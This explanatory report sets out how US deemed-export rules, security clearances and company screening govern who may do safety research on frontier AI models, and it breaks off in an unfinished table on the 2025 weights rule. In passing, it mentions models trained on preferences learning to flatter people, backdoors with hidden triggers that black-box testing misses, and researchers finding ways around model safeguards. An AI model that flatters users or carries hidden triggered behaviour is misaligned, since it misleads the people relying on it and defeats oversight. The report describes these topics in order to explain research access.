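# Deemed export rules, security clearances and staff screening: who may do safety research on frontier AI models

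## What safety research on frontier models needs, and the three gates to it

Safety research on AI is work to find, explain or prevent harmful behaviour in AI models. Much of it concerns frontier models, which are among the most capable at a given time. A handful of companies build most of these models and keep them on their own servers, so researchers need permission to look inside them. In the United States, that permission can depend on three things. Export law restricts which foreigners may see certain technology, even inside the country. Federal agencies grant the security clearances that people need to see classified information. And the AI companies choose which employees and outsiders to trust with their models.

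Defence contractors, chip makers and universities have worked under the first two sets of rules for decades. AI companies gave them less thought until June 2026, when an export order led Anthropic to cut off its foreign staff from two of its Claude models, as Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recounts.

### The kinds of safety research

Alignment researchers try to make a model do what its developers and users intend. In one common training method, people compare pairs of answers, and the model is rewarded for giving the kind they prefer. A model trained this way can learn to flatter people instead of informing them. A researcher might measure the flattery, look for its source in the training data, retrain the model, and then check whether the fix works on questions that are new to the model.

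Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. When the model runs, the weights turn each input into intermediate numbers called activations. A researcher can train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect a pattern in the activations that goes with some property of the answer. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) mention "lying" and "honesty" as examples of what such tools can reveal in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

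Dangerous-capability testing measures whether a model could help someone do serious harm, for instance by testing whether it can break into a simulated company network. Testers often want a "helpful-only" version of the model, one that was never trained to refuse harmful requests. If the ordinary version doesn't do a task, they may not be able to tell whether it was incapable or refused.

### Levels of access

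How much of this a person can do depends on what they can get at.

| Access | What a researcher can do with it |
|---|---|
| Published papers | Read the methods and results, and repeat the experiment on another model |
| Downloadable models | Run, inspect and retrain the model on one's own machines |
| Questions to a closed model ("black-box") | Send inputs and read the outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning |
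| Partial view of the internals ("grey-box") | See the probability the model gives to each possible next word, view some activations, retrain the model on one's own data |
| White-box access | Read and change the activations, see how a small change anywhere in the model would alter its output, retrain it towards an objective of one's own |
| Training code and data ("outside-the-box") | Study how the model came to behave as it does, and try changes to the training itself |
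| Unreleased internal models | Any of the above, before the public has the model |

The last row covers which model a person can access, rather than how deep that access goes. This matters because only testing before release can stop a bad release.

The labels are not fully settled. Charnock and colleagues count a helpful-only model as black-box access and retraining on custom data as grey-box, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classes both as outside-the-box access, along with source code and training data. Two evaluators who each report "black-box access" may therefore have had quite different levels of access.

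Downloadable models give anyone white-box access, and researchers can do a good deal of interpretability work on them. But companies do not usually offer their most capable models for download, so a researcher who finds something in a smaller open model has to guess whether it also holds for the most capable ones.

Auditors can also learn something just by querying a model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends this black-box access as the minimum an auditor should have, because it yields concrete evidence about how the actual system behaves. But it shouldn't be the only access auditors have, because they can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs and their results depend heavily on how well they choose them. Charnock and colleagues also report that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors (hidden triggers that switch on bad behaviour).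 Attacks that tamper with a model's internals can uncover dangerous capabilities that querying misses. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) likewise concludes that white-box and outside-the-box access allow substantially more scrutiny.

Time also limits outside evaluations. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most such evaluations.

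Much of the access that improves research also makes theft and misuse easier if the person who has it is dishonest or careless. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* states that, leaving aside resources, the stronger an auditor's access, the closer the auditor is to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. Even with grey-box access, the probabilities a model returns can reveal its size and parts of its design. With activations and gradients (the numbers that show how the output responds to small changes), a skilled attacker might recover some of the weights. A helpful-only model is also useful to the kind of attacker a tester is meant to imagine.

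A company can partly solve this problem by giving researchers white-box access without handing over a copy of the model. They can work through an interface that keeps the weights on the company's servers, or come to its offices. Charnock and colleagues think that such measures, along with logging and non-disclosure agreements, can probably contain the risk. This judgement relies on practice in other industries, and nobody has yet shown that it holds at scale on a frontier model. Charnock and colleagues say that the more ambitious privacy-preserving tools still need to become more efficient on large computations. They also suggest white-box access for models that represent a sudden jump in capability, which are the models a government has most reason to guard.

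### Export law

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian goods and technology that also have military uses. The State Department runs the stricter International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and military technical data. Both apply to controlled information shared inside the United States, including in conversation or on a computer screen. Under the EAR, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the US counts as an export to that person's home country, usually called a deemed export.

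Officials first consider the technology and the person's nationality. According to BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024), an employer needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same item to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A company might therefore need a licence to show a file to a Chinese engineer but not to a Canadian one. BIS considers personal history only at the licensing stage, when it reads a résumé covering education, jobs, research and military service, and assesses whether the technology might end up with someone who should not have it.

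The deemed export rules depend on who counts as foreign. BIS defines a foreign person as anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident (a green-card holder) or a "protected individual" under immigration law, which includes refugees and people granted asylum. Foreign governments are also foreign persons, as are companies and other bodies not organised to do business in the United States. Length of residence doesn't matter, so an engineer who has spent a decade in California on work visas is still a foreign person. A refugee may stop being a foreign person on the day the government grants refugee status.

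In everyday compliance work, "US person" means the opposite of "foreign person". Boston College's *Key Definitions*, written for the university's own researchers, uses the term this way but warns that its meaning can shift even within one set of regulations. Under certain EAR rules, including one against supporting the spread of weapons of mass destruction, "US person" includes anyone in the United States. A Chinese doctoral student in Boston is therefore a foreign person when a professor wants to show her controlled source code, but a US person under the rules on helping a foreign missile programme. The ITAR definition in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) has no such overlap because it excludes anyone who is a foreign person.

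### Security clearances

A security clearance is a government's decision, based on a person's reliability, that the person may see classified information. Technology that is export-controlled but not classified doesn't require one. People can't apply for a clearance on their own. According to the *FAQs* of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which handles most clearance cases, the employer must first determine that a job requires access to classified information, and only then starts the process for whoever holds the job. Even a cleared person may see only the classified information their work requires, a condition known as need-to-know.

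A green card exempts its holder from the deemed-export rules but does not qualify them for a clearance. American Public University's *U.S. Government Security Clearances*, a guide for students, says that non-citizens cannot obtain one. Non-citizens with critical skills may receive a Limited Access Authorization, which is narrower than a clearance.

Most safety research involves nothing classified, so most safety researchers never need a security clearance. A clearance is needed when a test draws on classified information, such as what a weapons designer would find useful.

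### Company screening

The third gate is staff screening by the companies themselves. They screen for insider risk, the chance that someone with authorised access will steal, leak or sabotage, willingly or under pressure. Employment and privacy law limits how they may screen, but within those limits they set their own standard and can refuse people whom the government would allow.

This gate is often closed to outsiders. *Frontier AI Auditing* finds that third-party access to frontier systems still depends on the developer's discretion and is often limited to black-box access. An academic with a clean record can be denied access without anyone checking that record.

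The three gates affect some kinds of safety research more than others. Interpretability research on a closed model depends mainly on the company, because it requires access to the model's internals. Alignment work that changes how a model is trained needs source code, which the deemed-export rule explicitly names. Dangerous-capability testing may be the most exposed. Just Security points out that a chemical, biological or nuclear test before release could draw controlled information out of the model and disclose it to the tester, even if the model itself is not controlled. On that reading, a foreign tester could receive a deemed export from the model without a colleague sharing anything.

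### One researcher at three gates

Mei, a hypothetical researcher, was born in Shanghai and is still a Chinese citizen. She holds a US green card and studies interpretability at an AI company in San Francisco. As a permanent resident, she is not a foreign person under export law, so the company needs no deemed-export licence to show her its training code. The company has also screened her background, found no cause for concern, and given her access to the weights of an unreleased model.

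The company then agrees with a government laboratory to test whether the model could help someone design a nuclear weapon, and the test questions are classified. Mei cannot hold a clearance because she is not a citizen. The laboratory might seek a Limited Access Authorization for her, but it would have to show that the project needs her particular skills. Without that authorization, she cannot read the questions her colleagues ask the model, even though she may study all of its weights.

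Her former professor has the opposite problem. He is a US citizen with a current clearance from defence work, so the deemed-export rules do not apply to him and the laboratory could show him the questions if he needed them. But the company does not give white-box access to anyone outside its staff.

### The question of cost

Does keeping people like these out for security reasons hold back safety research, and if so, by how much? Safety alone may justify keeping some people out, since a thief who copied a frontier model's weights could remove its safeguards and run it unmonitored. The harm from keeping people out is harder to see, because it consists of experiments that nobody ran and faults that nobody found in time. Its size depends partly on how many capable people the gates turn away, whether somebody else could have done the same work, and whether shallower access would have been enough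 for it. By a 2023 count that Just Security cites, roughly 70 percent of leading US-based researchers in the field were foreign-born or foreign-educated, though many of them, like Mei, are presumably not foreign persons in law.

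## When showing someone technology counts as an export

A company can show its training code to a researcher with a green card without a deemed export licence, but it might need one to show the same code to a colleague on a visa. The current rule, in BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, sets out what counts as showing the colleague the code and which country the colleague is treated as coming from.

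BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*, which date from before 2013 but remain on the agency's website, justify the rule on the grounds that people disclose know-how most effectively when they work next to each other in a laboratory or on a factory floor. Under the rule, a company may employ any foreigner who has permission to work in the country, and needs a licence only for some of what it then shows or tells them.

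### Technology, source code and release

BIS's *Definitions of terms as used in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce, use, operate, install, maintain, repair, overhaul or refurbish an item. It can take any form, including a drawing, a formula, a conversation or what someone learns by looking at a machine.

For many items, the control covers only the information "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled level of performance. In BIS's example, a product is controlled if it runs at 400 megahertz or more. Three production techniques get a manufacturer to 399 megahertz, and two more get it to 400. Only those two are controlled because of the product, even though making it takes all five. An employer that can separate them from the rest could therefore let a foreign engineer work on most of the process without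 a licence.

The deemed export rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, but not object code, the compiled version that a machine runs. This is probably because source code shows a reader how the program works, while object code mostly just lets them run it. A foreign employee can therefore run a controlled program at her desk in California without a deemed export. Emailing the same program to a colleague abroad would be an ordinary export. Encryption software has its own definition, under which an export happens when the code leaves the country or goes to a foreign embassy or affiliate.

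A "release" happens when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals technology or source code, or when someone shares either in speech or writing. The preamble to BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) explains that a brief look at equipment may reveal nothing, and that being able to open a file is not a release. Three commenters asked BIS to state in the regulation itself that only actual access counts. BIS declined, saying the intent was already clear, so employers who rely on this point have to cite the preamble.

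In a company with a large shared code base, an engineer whose account can open a restricted folder has received nothing until she opens it. If she uses her password to open it, she has caused a release herself and can be liable even if she didn't know the folder held controlled code. A colleague who gave her the password is also liable if he knew it would lead to an unlicensed release.

### Classification and country

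Some information falls outside the EAR, including most published material and the results of fundamental research. For anything else, the employer looks for an entry on the Commerce Control List, which has ten categories, each split into five groups. The entry for AI model weights, for example, is 4E091, where 4 stands for computers and E for technology. BIS announced in 2025 that it would not enforce the rule that created this entry. Each entry gives the reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology, and these determine which countries an export needs a licence for. Anything subject to the EAR but not on the list is called EAR99 and usually needs no licence.

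The employer then works out the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. BIS gives the example of an Indian citizen who becomes a permanent resident of the United Kingdom. For export purposes he counts as British, even when he visits Germany or moves to the United States, as long as he keeps his UK residency. He also counts as British if he becomes a British citizen and keeps his Indian citizenship, because the later citizenship determines his status. When the answer is unclear, an employer can ask BIS, which will consider the person's family, professional, financial and employment ties.

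It can be hard to tell whether somebody has "permanent residency" in a foreign country, since countries grant many kinds of status. Commenters raised this problem before the 2016 rule. BIS agreed the concern was valid but judged the issue too complex to settle in that rule. The regulation still used the same phrase in August 2026.

A person's current employer can matter too. The Entity List names foreign organisations that face special export restrictions. In one of its answers, BIS considers an Indian engineer who used to work for a listed organisation. His new American employer needs a licence only for technology that it would need a licence to send to India. In another answer, the engineer is still employed by the listed organisation but is on sabbatical. BIS treats anything he learns as going to that organisation, so the American company needs a licence to share any technology subject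 to the EAR with him, even if it is not controlled for India. By the same reasoning, a lab would need a licence to share much more technology with a visiting scholar on leave from a listed university than with one who had resigned.

### Licence exceptions

A licence exception lets an exporter who meets its conditions export without applying for a licence. One exception, TSR, covers some technology and software controlled only for national-security reasons. The recipient's country must be on an approved list, and the recipient must promise in writing not to pass the material on. Another, ENC, covers certain encryption products.

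According to Just Security, these exceptions mostly benefit nationals of US partner countries, letting companies release some controlled technology to them, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. China is the largest source of foreign-trained elite AI researchers, so the need for individual licences most affects the group that AI companies most often recruit from abroad.

### One file, four people

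Suppose an AI company holds a file of source code that needs a licence for China and Iran but not for Canada or the United Kingdom, and no exception applies. The table's last column shows what would change if the file were military technical data under the ITAR.

| Person | Under the EAR | Under the ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen in California on a work visa | Deemed export to China; licence needed | Deemed export to China; the policy is to deny licences |
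| Canadian citizen in California on a work visa, born an Iranian citizen | Deemed export to Canada; no licence needed | Deemed export to both Canada and Iran |
| Green-card holder in California, of any nationality | No export | No export |
| British citizen in London | Ordinary export to the UK; no licence needed | Ordinary export to the UK; authorisation needed unless an exemption applies |

The second row shows the main difference between the two sets of rules. Under the EAR, only the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency counts. Under the ITAR, as Boston College explains, the release counts as an export to every country where the person holds or has ever held citizenship, and to any country where they now hold permanent residency. A release to the Canadian engineer would therefore still count as an export to Iran under the ITAR even if he gave up his Iranian passport.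 The EAR test can also produce odd results. If he had been born Canadian and later became an Iranian citizen, he would be treated as Iranian under the EAR.

If the British colleague in London shows the file to a Chinese citizen on the same team, that is a deemed reexport, meaning a release abroad to someone from a third country. BIS's regulations allow this without a US licence if the London office has effective procedures against diversion, the Chinese employee is permanent and regular, and the release takes place in the UK. The office must also have met one of several further conditions. One is that the British government has given the employee a security clearance. Another is that the office has screened the employee for "substantive contacts" with a group of restricted countries that includes China, and has had them sign a non-disclosure agreement.

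If the same person moved to the company's California office on a work visa, the company would need an individual licence to show them the same file. BIS therefore accepts an employer's screening in place of a licence in London but not in California, where American authorities could check the screening more easily.

BIS limits the London route, though. It presumes that an employee with substantive contacts with a restricted country poses a risk of diversion, unless it decides otherwise. Such contacts include regular travel to the country and continuing contact with its nationals. Read literally, this definition could cover someone who phones their parents in Shanghai every week.

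### The Roth case

The best-known prosecution over foreign students' access to research was an ITAR case. John Reece Roth, an electrical engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, worked on a US Air Force project to control drones with plasma actuators, devices that use electrically charged gas to change the flow of air over a wing. He let two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, work with the project's technical data. In 2006 he also took project material to China, although a university export-control official had warned him that the project was controlled.

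A jury convicted Roth in 2008 of conspiracy, wire fraud and exporting defence articles and services without a licence, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. On appeal, he argued that prosecutors had to prove he knew the data was on the US Munitions List, which sets out what the ITAR controls. In *United States v. Roth* (2011), the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit rejected this argument, holding that a person acts wilfully if they know what they are doing is unlawful, even if they don't know the item is on the list.

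Roth was working under a military contract and had received a warning, so his conviction is weak evidence of what would happen to an engineer at an AI company who shares civilian code by mistake. But the company can still be fined for a mistake. *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk* (Upadhyay, 2026) puts the maximum civil fine at roughly $374,000 or more per violation under the EAR and over $1.2 million under the ITAR. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

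### Applying for one employee

An employer often has to decide before a person starts work whether it needs an export licence. Upadhyay explains that a company petitioning for an H-1B visa, the main visa for skilled workers, must certify on the form either that it needs no licence for the technology the worker will see, or that it needs one and will keep the worker away from the technology until it gets the licence.

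Each licence application covers one person, and BIS returns any application that lists several. The company submits copies of the person's passport, visa and work authorisation, along with a résumé, which BIS uses to judge the risk of diversion. The company must explain any gap in the person's education or employment. It also submits its technology control plan, which contains its written rules on who may access controlled technology.

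The main document is a letter of explanation, in which the company identifies the technology by its control list number, gives the address where the person will see it, and describes what the person will do with it and what the company hopes to gain. BIS warns that "for research purposes" is too vague. The letter must also limit what the person will see. Such limits probably suit an engineer on a production line better than a safety researcher, whose next experiment depends on the result of the last one. A researcher who finds something unexpected in one part of a model's training code may need to look at another part that the licence doesn't cover.

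BIS's stated policy is to approve an application if it sees no unacceptable risk of diversion and the company accepts the conditions. Under the standard conditions, the company reports every year on the employee's immigration and employment status, and the employee certifies in writing that they understand the licence and will not pass the technology on without any required authorisation. The licence lapses if the employee's visa or work authorisation lapses.

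Other departments, such as State, Defense and Energy, may also review the application. According to *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey of technology exporters by CSIS, a Washington think tank, each department that BIS consults has 30 days to make a recommendation. If the departments disagree, the case goes to a committee of officials and then, if necessary, to a more senior one.

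According to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025, the agency processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025 in an average of 62 days, up from 60 days in 2024. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports that in fiscal year 2023 BIS processed nearly 38,000 applications in an average of 38 days and approved 85 percent of them.

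BIS points out that 62 days is well within the 90-day statutory benchmark. A July letter to the agency, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), contrasts this with 38 days in 2023 and links the delays to the Commerce Department's loss of roughly 20 percent of its staff. The annual averages don't fit that explanation very well, since most of the increase had already happened by 2024. But the averages may understate the current problem, because they exclude applications that haven't been decided, and the letter cites reports that BIS is holding some applications indefinitely.

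These figures cover all kinds of licences, so they are only a rough guide to how long an application for one employee takes. CSIS found much longer waits among the companies it surveyed, though many of their applications concerned semiconductors. Chip companies waited an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025 even for exports to allies such as Canada and Japan, according to industry data cited by Transport Topics.

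While an application is pending, the company must keep the employee away from the controlled work. A two-month wait might be tolerable for a permanent employee, but for a short evaluation before a model's release it could be as bad as a refusal. At the average processing time in 2025, a licence application filed on the first day of the outside evaluators' week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have been answered more than seven weeks after they finished.

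### People already at work

When BIS adds a technology to the control list, foreign employees who have worked on it for years may need licences. BIS has twice relaxed the deemed export rule to limit this problem.

The first time was in October 2022, when the United States brought in new controls on advanced computing and chip manufacturing. BIS and other agencies excluded certain deemed exports from the new licence requirements. Companies could therefore keep releasing technology and source code covered by the exclusion to Chinese nationals in the United States without a licence. The Commerce Department's inspector general later reviewed BIS's controls on exports to China, checking 76 of 17,801 approved licence applications and finding no improper approvals (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*). The sample was small and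 did not cover releases under the exclusion, because those never went through licensing.

The second case is BIS's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions*, published in September 2024. It placed worldwide controls on quantum computers, some chip-making tools, machines that print metal parts, and a new transistor design called gate-all-around. Without special provisions, the new controls on technology and source code could have forced laboratories to take foreign physicists and engineers off their own projects while applying for licences.

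Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, describe two ways the rule avoids this. It excludes deemed exports of some of the technology from the new controls, so that research and development already under way can continue. For certain other technology and software, it creates a general licence, which authorises deemed exports in advance to everyone who meets its terms. The employer doesn't apply for each person, so the government can't vet them beforehand, but the employer must file an annual report of releases under the licence.

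The rule also created a licence exception, IEC, for exports to countries that adopt equivalent controls. BIS gave companies until November 5, 2024, two months after most of the rule took effect, to comply with the quantum controls for certain destinations, so they had time to apply for licences and change their procedures.

Both rules show that BIS can restrict sending a technology abroad without cutting off the foreign researchers who already work on it in the United States. But BIS has to write that protection into each new control. Otherwise the ordinary deemed export rule applies to existing staff as well as new hires from the day the control takes effect.

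## What publication and fundamental research exempt

Scientists at American universities work beside foreign colleagues without deemed export licences, mostly because two exclusions keep open science outside the EAR. One covers published information, and the other covers the results of fundamental research, which roughly means research that scientists do in order to publish it. Information outside the EAR needs no BIS licence for anyone, so the exclusions apply much more widely than the licence exceptions that mostly help nationals of partner countries. BIS gives the example of a researcher who wants to share results with an Iranian expert in a field where exports to every country except Canada need a licence. If the results come from fundamental research, the researcher needs no BIS licence. The Treasury's sanctions on Iran are a separate matter.

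Information that qualifies for neither exclusion may still need no licence, because it may be EAR99. The exclusions matter most when BIS has put a technology on its control list or has ordered a company to treat it as controlled.

### Published information

Under section 734.7 of the EAR, unclassified technology or software is published once it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Ways of publishing it include putting it in a public library, posting it on an open website, or selling it by subscription to anyone who wants it. Sending a manuscript to co-authors, journal reviewers or conference organisers also counts, provided the author intends to make it public if it is accepted.

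Conference talks count as published if the conference is open. BIS says an invitation-only meeting can still be open if the organisers choose attendees for their scientific competence and let them take notes. A meeting that bans notes is not open, so a closed-door AI safety workshop with that rule would not qualify, even if every expert in the field could apply to attend.

Publishing controlled technology can remove it from export control. Before BIS revised the definition of "published" in 2016, one commenter called internet posting a "loophole", since a site might be obscure and the posting brief. BIS still confirmed that published technology is outside the EAR. The regulation makes exceptions for certain encryption software, which led to court cases in the 1990s, and for computer files that a machine can use to make gun parts, so both can remain controlled after publication. BIS also agreed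 with a commenter that the definition doesn't address information posted by someone other than its rightful owner, and pointed to other laws that might apply. It is therefore unclear whether the EAR would still cover a company's model weights if a thief posted them online.

Downloadable models are the most important published material for safety researchers. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that the 2025 control list entry for model weights excluded any model that meets the definition of published. In the preamble to the rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security described not requiring licences for open-weight models as "consistent with its general practice". A Chinese student in Boston can therefore download such a model and study its weights without anyone applying for a licence.

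Some downloadable models come with licence conditions, though. Copyright alone doesn't stop weights from counting as "published", but a licence that forbids users to pass them on looks like a restriction on dissemination. BIS's stated practice suggests that it doesn't read the definition of "published" so strictly, but a developer who wants to be sure would do better to release the weights without that condition.

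### What counts as fundamental research

Under section 734.8, fundamental research is work in science, engineering or mathematics with results that "ordinarily are published and shared broadly". The scientists must also not have agreed to any limits meant to protect a company's secrets or national security. The exclusion covers technology and software that come out of such research, as long as the researchers intend to publish them. Under BIS's rule, this intent counts only if the researchers are free to publish without restriction, so wanting to publish isn't enough if someone else can prevent it.

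Review before publication is the most common problem. A company that sponsors university research may check a paper for patentable ideas, if this delays publication only temporarily. It may also check that the paper doesn't accidentally reveal secrets it gave the researchers. But if the sponsor considers whether to keep the new results as trade secrets, the research no longer qualifies. BIS applies this rule even if the sponsor would need the researcher's voluntary cooperation to keep the results secret.

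A restriction on part of a project affects only that part. In one of BIS's examples, government-funded scientists studying anthrax bacteria accept a security review of their papers. Anything the reviewers hold back becomes subject to the EAR, while the rest of the methods and results stay outside it. A method also becomes subject to the EAR if a scientist alone decides to leave it out of a paper because of security concerns. This could affect AI safety researchers who find a way around a model's safeguards and withhold the details until the company fixes the problem, because the details would be subject to the EAR until then. If they were also on the control list, showing them to a foreign colleague could require a licence. The change isn't retroactive, so showing colleagues the details before deciding to withhold them would not be an illegal export.

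A project can also lose the exclusion if it limits who may join the team. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research centre in California, tells its staff that the exclusion applies only if they have accepted no citizenship-based restrictions on the research team. BIS's own rule is slightly less strict for government-funded work, whose results still qualify if the researchers have satisfied all the government's controls and are free to publish. In another of BIS's examples, the Defense Department has ninety days to review papers and must approve any foreign national who joins the project. The researchers can share their results within those terms, but any release that violates them is subject to the EAR.

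BIS makes no such allowance for private projects. If an AI company kept Chinese nationals off a safety project for national-security reasons, that restriction could bring the results under export control. The company would then need to check the nationality of everyone else who saw them.

### What goes into the research

The exclusion covers what research produces, but it does not exempt controlled technology that researchers receive to do the work. BIS gives the example of a British and American university project on the Marburg virus. The scientists can discuss their methods and results across the Atlantic without a licence, but they need one to send the virus samples to Britain.

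Whether the EAR covers shared information depends on whether the researchers may publish it. Suppose a company wants to share proprietary information with a university group that includes a Chinese scientist. BIS treats the sharing as outside the EAR if the agreement lets the university publish the information freely. If the agreement forbids publication, the company must check whether the information needs a licence for China before sharing it.

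When BIS proposed a note in 2015 stating that research inputs don't normally qualify for the fundamental research exemption, six commenters objected that the note arbitrarily narrowed the exemption. BIS simplified the wording but kept the principle. An outside team whose contract lets it publish everything it learns about a closed model could therefore still need a licence before a foreign member looks at the model's training code.

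### The Corson report and NSDD-189

The idea of protecting fundamental research dates from the late Cold War, when American officials worried that the Soviet Union was getting military technology from universities and scientific meetings. The National Academy of Sciences set up a panel, led by former Cornell University president Dale Corson, to study the problem. In *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), the panel concluded that a good deal of American technology was reaching the Soviet Union, but very little of it through open science.

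The Corson panel recommended leaving most university research unrestricted and classifying work that clearly needed secrecy. For a small grey area between the two, it suggested milder limits, such as keeping nationals of certain countries off a project or giving the government time to comment on a paper before publication.

President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), issued in September 1985, set the policy that the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security required control over federally funded fundamental research, the government was to classify it. *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, states that the directive otherwise forbids restrictions on conducting or reporting such research, "except as provided in applicable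 U.S. Statutes".

That last phrase allows export controls. When BIS proposed its new definitions in 2015, a commenter argued that classification was the only way the government could restrict research it had funded. BIS rejected this in its 2016 final rule, saying it can also control unclassified technology, including the results of government-funded research that fails the tests in section 734.8. NSDD-189 therefore protects research only while it meets the definition of fundamental research.

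The directive still stands in 2026. Mayer Brown described it as "still-current" in March, and the EAR in force in August still contained the exclusion that grew out of it. A president could withdraw the directive without Congress's approval, but the exclusion would remain in the EAR unless BIS separately amended the regulations.

The US government has meanwhile added conditions to research funding. In August 2026 the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) described American research as open, but its plans included automated vetting of research proposals and continuous monitoring of some funded projects. It would also deny fundamental research funding to high-risk organisations, including companies on a list of Chinese military companies. According to the Association of American Universities, the defence act for fiscal year 2025 bars Pentagon funding for universities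 that do fundamental research with certain listed foreign institutions. A further proposal would have made universities track some Pentagon-funded researchers after they left and report any work for designated foreign organisations, but Mayer Brown reports that it did not pass.

The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* explains that these policies generally apply to federally funded research, so they hardly affect an AI company that pays for its own safety work. But NSDD-189's rule about classification also covers only federally funded research, so the company can rely only on the exclusions in the EAR.

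### An interpretability study from start to finish

Jun, a hypothetical Chinese citizen on a work visa, does interpretability research at an AI company in San Francisco. He wants to know whether a probe can detect when a model gives an answer that it internally represents as false. Suppose exporting the company's closed weights and training code to China requires a licence.

Jun starts with a downloadable model from another developer. He can read its weights and activations freely because the model is published. If he retrains it and the company doesn't publish the new weights, the exclusion no longer clearly covers them.

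The probe works, so Jun wants to try it on the company's own best model. Neither exclusion plausibly applies to that model's weights. The company sells the public access to the model's answers, but it hasn't published the weights. The weights are also an input to Jun's research, so his plan to publish the findings makes no difference. The company would need a licence before releasing the weights to him. It could instead ask an American colleague to run the probe and give Jun only the scores. That would probably be safer legally, although detailed enough scores might still reveal controlled technology, and Jun couldn't examine the model's internals when a score surprised him.

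The colleague does this and writes half of the paper. Until the company has reviewed the draft, whether it is controlled depends on its contents and the purpose of the review. BIS doesn't count information about an item's basic function or purpose as technology, so a sentence saying that the model sometimes gives false answers probably isn't controlled. A description of how the company built the model could well be. If the company reserves the right to withhold the findings for commercial reasons, the fundamental research exclusion doesn't yet apply, and the colleague should check her half before showing it to Jun.

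Once the company clears the paper without restrictions, and the two of them intend to publish it, the fundamental research exclusion applies even before the paper appears. After it appears, anyone may read it under the exclusion for published information, which covers only what the paper contains. If the company had the colleague remove the number of layers in the model, that number is still unpublished, and publishing the paper gives her no new right to share it with Jun.

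Finally, they post the probe's code on a public website. This publishes the code too, unless it contains encryption software of the kind that stays controlled. Foreign researchers can download it and use it on open models. If the code includes part of the company's internal software for reading activations, posting it publishes that part as well, so the company has good reason to check the code before release.

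### Whether a company safety team does fundamental research

The answer matters because Jun's company, like most employers, decides what its staff may publish. BIS has settled part of the question. In principle, the kind of institution doing the research doesn't matter, and BIS lists industry among the places where fundamental research happens. BIS looks mainly at the type of research and at whether the researchers intend to publish it and are free to do so. A safety team that regularly publishes its methods and findings therefore has a reasonable claim to the exclusion. The company can also keep part of a study secret without losing the exclusion for the rest, because restrictions apply to each part separately.

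The exemption for fundamental research depends on the freedom to publish, which company scientists may not have. BIS gives the example of a scientist who studies high-powered lasers in a corporation's basic-research laboratory, must submit her results for review before publishing them, and wants to discuss them with a visiting colleague from Vietnam. BIS says she may need a licence. Her work may qualify as fundamental research if the company reviews papers only to protect patents and the proprietary information it gave her, but her results are subject to the EAR if the review lets the company withhold them.

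An AI company's review would have to be narrow to pass this test. The company could remove its model's architecture from a paper, since it supplied that information to the team. It could not reserve the right to withhold a finding on the grounds that it would help a competitor. The company would probably struggle to argue that everything a safety team learns about its model is the company's own information, because BIS distinguishes between information the company provided and the results of the research. A new way of detecting deception, or of removing a model's safeguards, is a result the team discovered.

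The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule in force in 2012 had a separate paragraph for companies. Under it, corporate research became fundamental "at such time and to the extent that the researchers are free" to make it public. BIS dropped this paragraph in 2016, when it merged the rules for universities, federal laboratories and companies, but its current answers work in much the same way. The laser scientist can talk to her Vietnamese colleague as soon as the company has cleared the results, even before they are published.

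A company safety team therefore probably does produce fundamental research, but the exclusion protects a paper only once it has been cleared for publication. It probably doesn't protect the earlier notes, failed experiments and half-finished code, where most of the collaboration happens, unless the team was free to publish those too. University researchers are better placed because BIS presumes their work is fundamental unless the facts show otherwise.

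A company could improve its team's position by promising in advance that the team may publish whatever it finds, subject only to the two permitted checks. But it would then give up the power to hold back a dangerous discovery, which a responsible company may not want to do. BIS's rule partly solves this problem, because research that scientists voluntarily submit to the US government for review still counts as intended for publication if they release it in line with that review. The rule has no matching provision for a company's own security review.

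## When a model itself is controlled: the 2025 weights rule and the 2026 order on Anthropic

Under the deemed export rule, an employer has to know what a foreign colleague has received. With an AI model, that could be the weights, an output such as an answer about missile guidance, or simply access to the model, regardless of what it answers.

BIS put the weights of the largest closed models on its control list in January 2025. In June 2026 the Commerce Department went much further by requiring a licence before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's models. Officials have paid less attention to models' outputs, though some lawyers argue that existing law covers them.

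These approaches affect different people. Suppose an American company has a closed model that is large enough for the 2025 rule.

| Person | Control on weights (2025 rule as written) | Control on outputs | Control on access (June 2026 order) |
|---|---|---|---|
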